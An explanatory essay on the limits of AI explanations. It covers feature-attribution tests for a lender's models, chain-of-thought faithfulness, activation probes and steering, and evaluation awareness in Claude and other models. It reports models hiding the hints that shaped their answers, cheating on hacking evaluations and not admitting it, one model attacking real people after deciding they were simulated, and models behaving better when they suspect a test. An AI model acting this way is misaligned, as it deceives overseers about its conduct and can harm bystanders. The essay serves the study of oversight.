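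Agreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs of methods placed less than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and a sampled version of SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

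The pattern of agreement suggests that some of the conflict arises because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The lender should therefore compare methods that measure the same thing, such as TreeSHAP and sampled Shapley values with the same background loans. If those differ by more than sampling error, something is wrong with the calculation.

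*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six attribution methods on language classifiers and found that they systematically favoured certain word positions and word types. Two methods with the same bias could agree for that reason alone.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

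### Randomising what the model learned

An explanation of a trained model should change if somebody destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is an attribution drawn over an image, with the important pixels highlighted. The researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original map.

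Maps from plain gradients changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same even after randomisation had erased what the network had learned. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the contributions were scrambled almost at once, which someone judging by eye would have missed. The researchers also showed that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produces images much like some saliency maps.

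In a second experiment, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them with over 95% accuracy. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Later work weakened the case against guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the weight test's result depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to its outline. The researchers therefore built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the test on these images. Failure on one task is therefore a reason to try another before rejecting the method.

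The lender's trees have no weights to scramble, but the lender can retrain them on shuffled repayment records. It should then compare the two models' attributions numerically for many applicants. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) plotted SHAP values for a breast-cancer classifier with 96% accuracy and for the same kind of classifier trained on random labels, and the two charts were hard to tell apart.

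### Removing the inputs ranked highest

If the missed payment drove a refusal, replacing it with an ordinary value should change the score more than replacing most other inputs. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the output changes when the top-ranked inputs are removed, and *sufficiency* measures how well those inputs alone preserve it.

An altered application may be unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for faithfulness. The attribution must predict the effect of a change within a stated tolerance, and the change must be valid for that model. For example, masking a word is valid only if the model's training data included masked text.

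Another solution, known as Remove and Retrain, is to retrain the model without the top-ranked inputs and measure how much accuracy it loses. But the retrained model isn't the one used to refuse the applicant, and it may recover the missing information from a related column.

Even a clear pass is easy to misread as evidence that an input predicts default, when it shows only that the model uses the input. Suppose one branch's software adds an error to the recorded debt, another column happens to contain that error, and the model subtracts it. Removing the second column would make the predictions worse, so an attribution that ranks it highly would pass, even though the column has no connection with who repays. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such an input a suppressor and lists SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and removal tests among the methods that assign it importance.

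Before running the test, the lender should also choose the replacement values and the number of inputs to remove. Seth and Sankarapu warn that people can adjust such settings until a favoured method scores well.

### Planting a shortcut

For the last check, the lender builds a model whose reasons it already knows. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that a network could learn the mark instead of the subject. A network counted as relying on the mark if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class. For a clean network, the limit was 10%.

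They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the mark. On their scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for images with the tag:

| Method | Hands, network using the tag | Hands, clean network | Dogs, network using the tag | Dogs, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
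| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag nearly as much when the network didn't use it as when it did. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag more strongly for the network that didn't use it than for the one that did. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

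An engineer often doesn't know what mark to look for and may have only images without it. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the methods produced maps that were only weakly similar between the two networks (0.35 to 0.39). The engineer would need a clean network to see this difference, and even then it might not be a warning sign, because the heart-trace results show that retraining alone can change the maps.

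Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a network with a shortcut was 4 when participants saw only its predictions and 3, which indicates doubt rather than rejection, when they also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The median fell to 2 only in the group that had been warned about possible shortcuts and given a method that tests for a concept the user names.

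*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scored explanations differently and concluded that some may detect unknown shortcuts after all. Both studies used neural networks, so the lender would need its own experiment. It could alter a copy of its data so that nearly all defaulters applied at three in the morning, train a test ensemble, and see whether TreeSHAP ranks the hour first. It should then try a shortcut spread over several columns of loan data, which would be harder to recognise as irrelevant than the words "Posting" and "Host" that LIME exposed in the atheism classifier.

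### Why some attributions can't answer local questions

An attribution can pass all six checks and still be useless for the question an applicant asks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves a general result of this kind. It covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear if the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

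A model with one input is enough to show why. Suppose the baseline is debt at 20% of income, the applicant's debt is at 40%, and the applicant wants to know whether paying some of it off would lower the estimated risk. Two models give these risks:

| Debt as a share of income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (baseline) | 10% | 10% |
| 35% | 25% | 35% |
| 38% | 28% | 32% |
| 40% (applicant) | 30% | 30% |

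By completeness, the attribution for debt is 30 − 10 = 20 points in both models. But reducing debt to 38% lowers the risk in model A and raises it in model B. Because the attribution is the same, any rule that uses it to guess the direction must give "lower" with the same probability *p* for both models. The rule is then right with probability *p* for model A and 1 − *p* for model B, which is no more accurate than flipping a coin with the same bias.

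Linearity extends the argument to models with more inputs. Adding either curve to a larger model that ignores debt changes the attributions by the same amount, so the attributions still can't show which curve was added.

The theorem establishes that these methods can fail, but not that they usually do. If most of the lender's models resemble model A, a positive attribution for debt will usually give the correct direction of debt's effect, and the lender can measure how often it does. The theorem also requires flexible models. The logistic regression can't produce model B, because increasing debt always moves its output in the same direction. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients need not add up to the output.

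*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising, since nobody should expect a simple sum to capture a very complicated function. It proves that attributions also fail on some very simple functions when inputs are correlated, and suggests scoring groups of inputs instead of single inputs.

The lender can still easily find out what the applicant wants to know by running the model at 38%. It can also test whether a different postcode would change the decision, or try 100 income levels to find the lowest one that would lead to a loan. Direct testing takes many more runs when a question involves many inputs at once, and somebody has to think of the question first. Attributions may help staff decide what to test, but the experiments with planted shortcuts give reason not to rely on this.

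### When the lender and the applicant want different things

So far the lender has wanted to know the truth about its model, but if a refused applicant may sue for discrimination, the lender has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for such situations, which they call *adversarial*, as opposed to *cooperative* ones like debugging.

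They start from the many choices open to the provider, who picks the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model. Each choice can be reasonable and still change the explanation. For one person in an income dataset, SHAP gave age a large contribution, while an attribution based on counterfactuals ranked capital gains first. On German credit data, they found over 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. Fewer than half of those that worked for a tree ensemble also worked for a logistic regression. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could be quite different even for those predictions.

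A provider can therefore choose a convenient explanation without falsifying anything, and an outsider has no correct explanation to compare it with. An examiner must be able to run the model even to check that the explanation matches it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly.

Researchers have also shown that providers can manipulate explanations to hide discrimination. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, argue that under EU non-discrimination law post-hoc explanations are often useful but can't be the only guarantee of fairness.

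Bordt and colleagues go further and say that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. They are right about "the reason" in general, but many narrower questions have one answer. For example, either the model would have approved this applicant without the missed payment or it wouldn't have, and a lender that gets this wrong has made a false statement. The Court of Justice later suggested in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case that roughly this kind of information might be enough of an explanation. But a lender with 100 true counterfactuals to choose from could still give the least embarrassing one.

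One reply is that a regulator could specify the method, the settings and the comparison group in advance, and the lender would deposit the background data before making any decisions. The lender then couldn't search for a convenient explanation after a complaint, but it could still choose, among equally accurate models, the one with the most convenient explanations.

Giving auditors *query access*, which lets them run the model on inputs they choose, addresses more of the problem. In the postcode example, an auditor who compared refusal rates would see the discrimination, even though changing only the ethnic group has no effect. Bordt and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how many legal questions query access can settle, and a thorough audit takes staff and money. Explanations also still have a use that they don't discuss. Applicants can't query the model, so they need the lender to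 tell them what counted, and the auditor can check a sample of those explanations.

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop using models that need post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. Like Rao, Rudin argued that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also disputed that switching to simple models means giving up accuracy, since they often do about as well on data with meaningful columns.

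Critics answer that complex models are often more accurate. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues got 76% from a tree ensemble and 74% from logistic regression, but with only 1,000 applicants, a gap of two points could easily be chance. Seth and Sankarapu also object that some models advertised as interpretable turned out not to be. For example, researchers once read language models' attention weights as explanations, but later work found them unfaithful. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested this.

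Rudin's argument strengthens the lender's case for going back to the logistic regression, but the lender would still have to test it for discrimination, because even a readable formula can discriminate through a variable such as postcode.

### Attribution on language models

The hospital has no such alternative because logistic regression cannot produce a discharge summary. Researchers have tried to adapt attributions and their tests to language models, and work in 2025 and 2026 revealed several new difficulties.

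The question that an attribution answers can itself be ambiguous. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model translating a sentence about a black dog into French, which has written "Le chien est" and is about to write "noir". An attribution for how the prompt led to "noir" concentrates on "black", while one for why "noir" came next also includes the French words already written. The same method gives a different attribution map for each question, and published maps often omit the question.

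Removal tests are also less informative. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing the sentences an attribution selected had a limited effect, because a model can write plausible text from memory. A discharge summary, for example, might contain a stock phrase whether or not the notes support it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that some tests remove more text for one method than for another, so a method can score well merely because more of the input remains. When the researchers held the amount constant, some methods picked out a few words that were enough to produce the answer, while others spread importance over much of the text.

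A few tests have a known correct answer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses subject-verb agreement. The subject of a sentence determines the form of the verb, so a good attribution for the verb should point to the subject. But success on this test is weak evidence that a method will work on medical notes. Broader comparisons tend to be small. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares its own methods with five others on six models and four measures of faithfulness, but uses only seven prompts.

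*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions on 116 features inside a language model. The researchers changed each feature and compared the effect with its SHAP value. SHAP values had a real but weak correlation with the size of the effect, at 0.26 in one set-up and 0.28 in the other. They did not predict the direction of the effect, which an explanation for a refused borrower has to get right. The correlations with direction were −0.05 and −0.16, and neither was statistically significant. In the first set-up, the weights of a simple linear classifier predicted direction much better, at 0.41.

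*Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, a position paper by Guo, Wu and Yiu for the 2026 ICML conference, concludes that no current method can meet the explainability rules for language models in finance. It covers six regulatory frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and American consumer-credit rules, and bases its conclusion on three technical problems.

Exact SHAP values are impractical to compute when every token counts as an input. But a lender can instead treat each field of an application form as one input and estimate the values from a sample. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) applied SHAP to language models that classified structured loan data.

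The second is that LIME's rankings vary between runs on the same input. Taking more samples reduces this variation but doesn't make the ranking faithful. Krishna and colleagues ran their sampling methods until the results settled or with far more samples than usual, and the methods still disagreed.

Guo and colleagues report that the model's written reasoning acknowledged the source of the bias in only 1 of 426 biased outputs. This is a good reason not to send applicants the model's own account, but it isn't evidence against attributions or direct tests. The finding matters in practice because banks are experimenting with language models that explain the decisions of other models, according to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026).

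"Cannot" is therefore too strong for a loan decision based on a form. A lender could run the same application 50 times unchanged and 50 times without the missed payment. If the model refused 46 times with the missed payment and 9 times without it, the missed payment clearly mattered, and the lender would have evidence for giving it as a reason. Guo and colleagues' claim is more defensible for financial advice in open conversation, which has no list of fields to change and no single decision to count.

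## Reading a language model's own account and its internals

Besides scores for the parts of the input, developers of language models publish two other kinds of explanation. One is the model's own account, which is either its *chain of thought* (the reasoning text it writes before its answer) or its reply when somebody asks how it reached the answer. The other comes from *white-box analysis*, in which researchers study the model's weights and its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. The hospital can read at least some of the model's own account for itself, but it depends on the provider's system card for white-box analysis, which requires the weights.

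### Testing a chain of thought with hints

Researchers can't look up the true reason for a model's answer, so they test its chain of thought by introducing a reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

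Some switches happen by chance, so a careful test corrects for them. Suppose a model answers 600 four-option questions without a hint and never picks the option the hint will favour. With the hint, 120 answers switch to the favoured option and 40 switch to one of the other two, an average of 20 each. About 20 of the 120 switches would therefore have happened anyway, and the hint caused the other 100. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 30 of those 100, the model disclosed the hint's influence 30% of the time.

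*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a test of this kind with six types of hint. Some were innocent, such as a user's opinion about the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When the hint was an answer described in the prompt as coming from unauthorised access to a system, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 only 19%. In most cases, then, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

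Other tests of R1 produced very different results. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Because results for the same model range from under 2% to nearly 95%, a single "faithfulness score" in a system card would mean little unless the provider also published the hints.

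A hint test can only show whether a model mentions an influence that researchers planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planting anything. One sign is a pair of contradictory answers. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when the rivers are swapped, and give a different argument each time. At least one answer is wrong, and the model may have written the arguments to fit a "yes" it was going to give anyway. Models trained to reason did better on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

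Researchers can also test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by altering it. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments that cut short, paraphrased or inserted mistakes into Claude models' chains of thought. If the answer stays the same after researchers delete the second half of the reasoning, that half was probably not needed to reach the answer, and so was plausible at best rather than faithful.

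The hospital could run its own hint test over the API. Staff would take 200 invented patient records that list an allergy, copy each one, and add to the copy a colleague's note that wrongly says the patient has no allergies. The model would then summarise both versions. Suppose the note causes the model to leave the allergy out of 40 summaries, and the model's reasoning mentions the note for 12 of those. A doctor who relied on the reasoning would miss the cause in the other 28. Many providers return only a summary of the chain of thought, so the full reasoning might mention the note in some of those 28 cases, but the doctor would still not see it.

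### Asking the model how it did something

People often ask a model how it arrived at an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared such a reply with the model's internals. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

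The schoolbook method gives the right answer, so checking the arithmetic could not have revealed the discrepancy. A likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add separately, in whatever way worked during training.

However, models do have some knowledge of themselves. For *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as writing insecure code or choosing risky gambles. The examples never described the behaviour, but the models could afterwards describe it to some extent, and one wrote that its code was insecure.

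Lindsey (2025) tested a more immediate kind of self-knowledge in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by adding a concept's activation pattern to a model's activations and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. In this experiment, a report of an injected thought was therefore good evidence of an injection, but the absence of a report was very little evidence against one.

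Results from 2026 show the same pattern in more practical settings. The UK AI Security Institute put five leading models through 475 test runs each on hacking tasks, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when testers asked the models about their behaviour, they identified the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Some wrote hardly any reasoning for the step where they cheated. In other cases, a model reasoned about whether an action was cheating and then did it anyway. The institute doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. It treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

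A model's statements can also conflict with what it does. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

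If the tool reports an omission ("I left out the second page"), the hospital's staff could use that as a reason to check the summary. A report that nothing is missing is not a good reason to skip the check. Guo and colleagues found that models' reasoning almost never acknowledged the source of a biased output, so a written account that doesn't mention bias is also poor evidence that there was none.

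### Four ways to read activations

Looking at activations avoids the model's own account, but it brings in errors of its own. Anthropic's system cards rely mainly on four techniques.

A *probe* tests for one concept. Researchers record activations on prompts that contain the concept and on matched prompts that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

*v* = average of *h* with the concept − average of *h* without it,

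where *h* is a list of activations. The score of a new activation is *v* · *h*, the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) on prompts that mention a test and (1, 2) on prompts that don't. Then *v* = (2, −1). A new activation of (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4, and one of (1, 2) scores 0. Real activations have thousands of numbers.

A probe picks up any difference between the two sets of prompts. If the prompts about tests are also more formal, a high score may reflect formality. The probe can also miss the concept if the model represents it differently in other situations.

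A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't require researchers to choose the concept first. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of patterns, called features:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, and each *f* is how strongly that pattern is present, which is zero for most features at any moment. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. In an example from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a bug in a training exercise had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. While the model considered doing this, a feature that Anthropic had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active.

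The label summarises the texts that activate the feature. It doesn't establish that the model felt guilt or that the feature affected what the model did. The autoencoder also misses anything its features don't capture, and Anthropic trained this one on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

An *activation verbalizer* turns an activation into a sentence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train it together with a second model, the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study:

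1. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards both for making the reproduction close to the original.

The verbalizer learns to include much of the information in its descriptions, because leaving most of it out would make a close reproduction impossible. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative as training went on, and that automated auditors with access to them were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

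A verbalizer's sentences are so easy to read that a reader can easily believe their errors. Anthropic warns that a verbalizer can invent details of the context, and relies on a concept only when the descriptions mention it consistently, preferably at several tokens. This removes occasional inventions, but it would miss the errors of a verbalizer that tends to report tests everywhere, because those errors would be consistent too.

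None of these three techniques shows that a concept influences the output. For that, researchers use *steering*, which changes the activations while the model is running:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. In the two-number example, α = −0.5 changes (2.5, 1) to (1.5, 1.5), and the probe's score falls from 4 to 1.5. If the model's behaviour also changes, the pattern had some influence on that behaviour. The pattern may carry other concepts, though. A large enough change in any direction will also disrupt a model, so researchers compare the result with the effect of random patterns of the same size.

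In Mythos Preview, features related to breaking rules were often active when the model did something destructive. When Anthropic steered the model by changing the strength of such features, the action became more likely in some contexts, while in others the model became more cautious or refused. Readers therefore can't predict whether a model will take an action just from finding that it represents the action as forbidden.

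*Circuit tracing*, which Lindsey and colleagues used for the addition example, is more ambitious. It maps how features at one stage activate features at the next, all the way to the output. In 2025 the researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, including the addition example, and even for those it captured only part of the computation. Understanding the circuit for a prompt of tens of words also took a few hours, so nobody could have traced a discharge summary based on 20 pages of notes.

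### Evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

The most important use of white-box analysis in recent system cards is to measure *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test results in its documentation will make its behaviour look better than it is. Sometimes a model states in its answer or reasoning that it is being tested, and developers can count those statements. They need to examine the model's activations to detect recognition that it doesn't state.

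Anthropic looked for both kinds in its automated audits of Mythos Preview, in which another AI model plays the user and sets up situations that might provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned an evaluation or monitoring. It then applied the verbalizer at the token just before each of Mythos Preview's replies, where information about the coming reply is often stored, and graded the resulting descriptions for signs that the model suspected a test.

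Anthropic found no sign of evaluation awareness, stated or unstated, in 83.0% of the model's turns. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. The remaining 7.6% showed awareness, and in most of those the model didn't mention it.

In one scenario, the model played a credit union's assistant. A user asked to add a beneficiary to their accounts and hinted that they might not live long. The model gently offered a crisis line number, and in its reasoning it consistently treated the user as someone who might be in distress. However, one of the verbalizer's descriptions was of an assistant being graded against a rubric. An auditor who read only the written reasoning would have concluded that the model treated the conversation as real.

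The 7.6% is a share of turns, and a conversation contains several. When Anthropic counted conversations instead, 71.3% had no unstated awareness, so nearly three in ten had some. Both numbers come from the same audits, and a reader could easily mistake either one for the overall rate.

As a control, Anthropic applied the method to 465 transcripts of its staff using Claude Code, its coding tool. Of about 2,700 turns, seven (roughly 0.3%) showed unstated awareness and none showed stated awareness. If the turns were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.1% to 0.5%. This low rate is the best evidence that the 7.6% is more than noise, because it shows that the verbalizer evidently doesn't report a test in every conversation.

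But the audits also differ from the control in subject matter. The audits are full of high-stakes situations, such as secrets that could be used for blackmail and impending shutdowns, while the control consists of programming. The verbalizer, or the model, may associate high-stakes situations with tests even when the situations are real. Anthropic acknowledges that the rate of false suspicion could be higher in high-stakes use. Real conversations about suicide or fraud would be a better comparison, though much harder to obtain with users' consent.

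Anthropic also built a probe from prompts that did or didn't describe the situation as a test. The probe was somewhat noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results. Both methods flagged the card's four detailed examples, including the credit union, with probe scores in the top 5%. This agreement makes those four examples more believable, but the overall rate rests on the verbalizer alone, and the weak correlation between the methods is a reason not to treat that rate as precise.

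### Suppressing the awareness

To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic repeated the audits while steering against it. It subtracted each of three patterns from the model's activations: one for recognising a test, one for being monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed. It used a tenth of the typical size of an activation, about the most it could subtract before the outputs became strange, and compared the results with those from random patterns.

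The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and misaligned behaviour increased moderately. Cooperation with users who wanted help to do harm increased most. Compliance with harmful system prompts and deception of users increased less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without any steering.

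This suggests that the ordinary audits made the model look somewhat safer than it was, mainly on misuse. The steering was weak, and if it left much of the awareness in place, the true effect is larger than measured. The effect could also be smaller, because the pattern for being monitored may overlap with general caution, so that suppressing it made the model careless for reasons unrelated to tests.

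Anthropic ran the suppression on an early version of Mythos Preview with slightly different scenarios, and it warns that all the white-box analyses in that part of the card used various early versions. Readers therefore can't correct the final model's audit scores by adding the measured increase.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) described cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. Here awareness distorted a measure of ability rather than safety. The June card for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 called rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 stated its awareness of being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did.

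In November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The Mythos 5.2 card also has a new white-box measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings link awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

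In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI models are weakening, some faster than expected.

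These figures look like a steep rise from 7.6% in April, but they count different things:

| Model and setting | What counts as awareness | Share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's audits | Signs of a suspected test in the model's text or the verbalizer's | Turns | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview, staff coding sessions | The same signs | Turns | About 0.3% |
| Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audits | Internal readings that connect awareness to a choice | Transcripts | 43% |
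| Mythos 5.2 pre-release, UK AISI's tests | The model considers that it might be in an alignment evaluation | Cases | 96% |

A model may consider a possibility much more often than it acts on it, so 43% and 96% could both be right even for identical tests. Only results from the same method can show a trend. The rise from 32% to 43% meets that condition if Anthropic used the same scenarios and judge each time.

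Cheema's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a score of 6 means that a judge saw a connection between awareness and a choice, but the choice might have been to refuse more firmly, play along, or mention the suspicion. A customer needs to know how much worse the model would have behaved without that awareness, which the April card at least tried to estimate.

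An outside experiment gives a rough answer for one task. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models an exercise with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the exercise was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. The sentence may also have worked as a hint to behave well. A control sentence that doesn't mention a test could help rule this out. Still, anyone with API access can run such a comparison, and it measures behaviour directly, without relying on an interpretation of the model's internals.

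Believing that it is in a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. Mythos 5 reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but they were real. A model that believes nothing is at stake may do things in a test that it would not do elsewhere, or do them outside a test because it wrongly thinks it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

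Anthropic accepts much of this. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company says in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. It has begun to build test scenarios from real internal transcripts, with realistic software around them. More realistic scenarios should make models less aware that they are being tested, but a low measured rate of awareness could also mean that the measurements failed to detect it.

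### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI has relied more on what its models write. When it released GPT-5 in 2025, it checked the chain of thought for deception in conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic, and reported a rate of 2.1%, down from 4.8% for its earlier model o3. Using data from real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but this method misses any deception that does not appear in the chain of thought.

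*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that models misbehaved covertly less often when their reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation, and more often when it showed the opposite. The paper presents this as a causal effect. The result agrees with Anthropic's suppression experiment, although the two teams studied different models, and OpenAI's work used the text of the models' reasoning while Anthropic's used activations. According to Business Standard, OpenAI reported a related problem in 2026 from an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which models became focused on solving a hacking evaluation and tried to access information about it.

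OpenAI also does white-box research. In 2025 it used sparse autoencoders to study emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had discovered, and found features that controlled it. OpenAI published this work as a research paper, so someone who read only a product's system card would not have come across it.

Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro included tests of situational awareness, which measure whether a model can work out facts about its own circumstances and use them. Because these tests measure ability, they don't show how often the model suspects it is being tested in ordinary audits. The report also described some of the model's reasoning in contradictory or impossible situations, including the remark "My trust in reality is fading". Google has also released Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models. Outsiders can use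 it to check white-box findings on these models, which they can't do for Claude, but the results don't carry over to Gemini.

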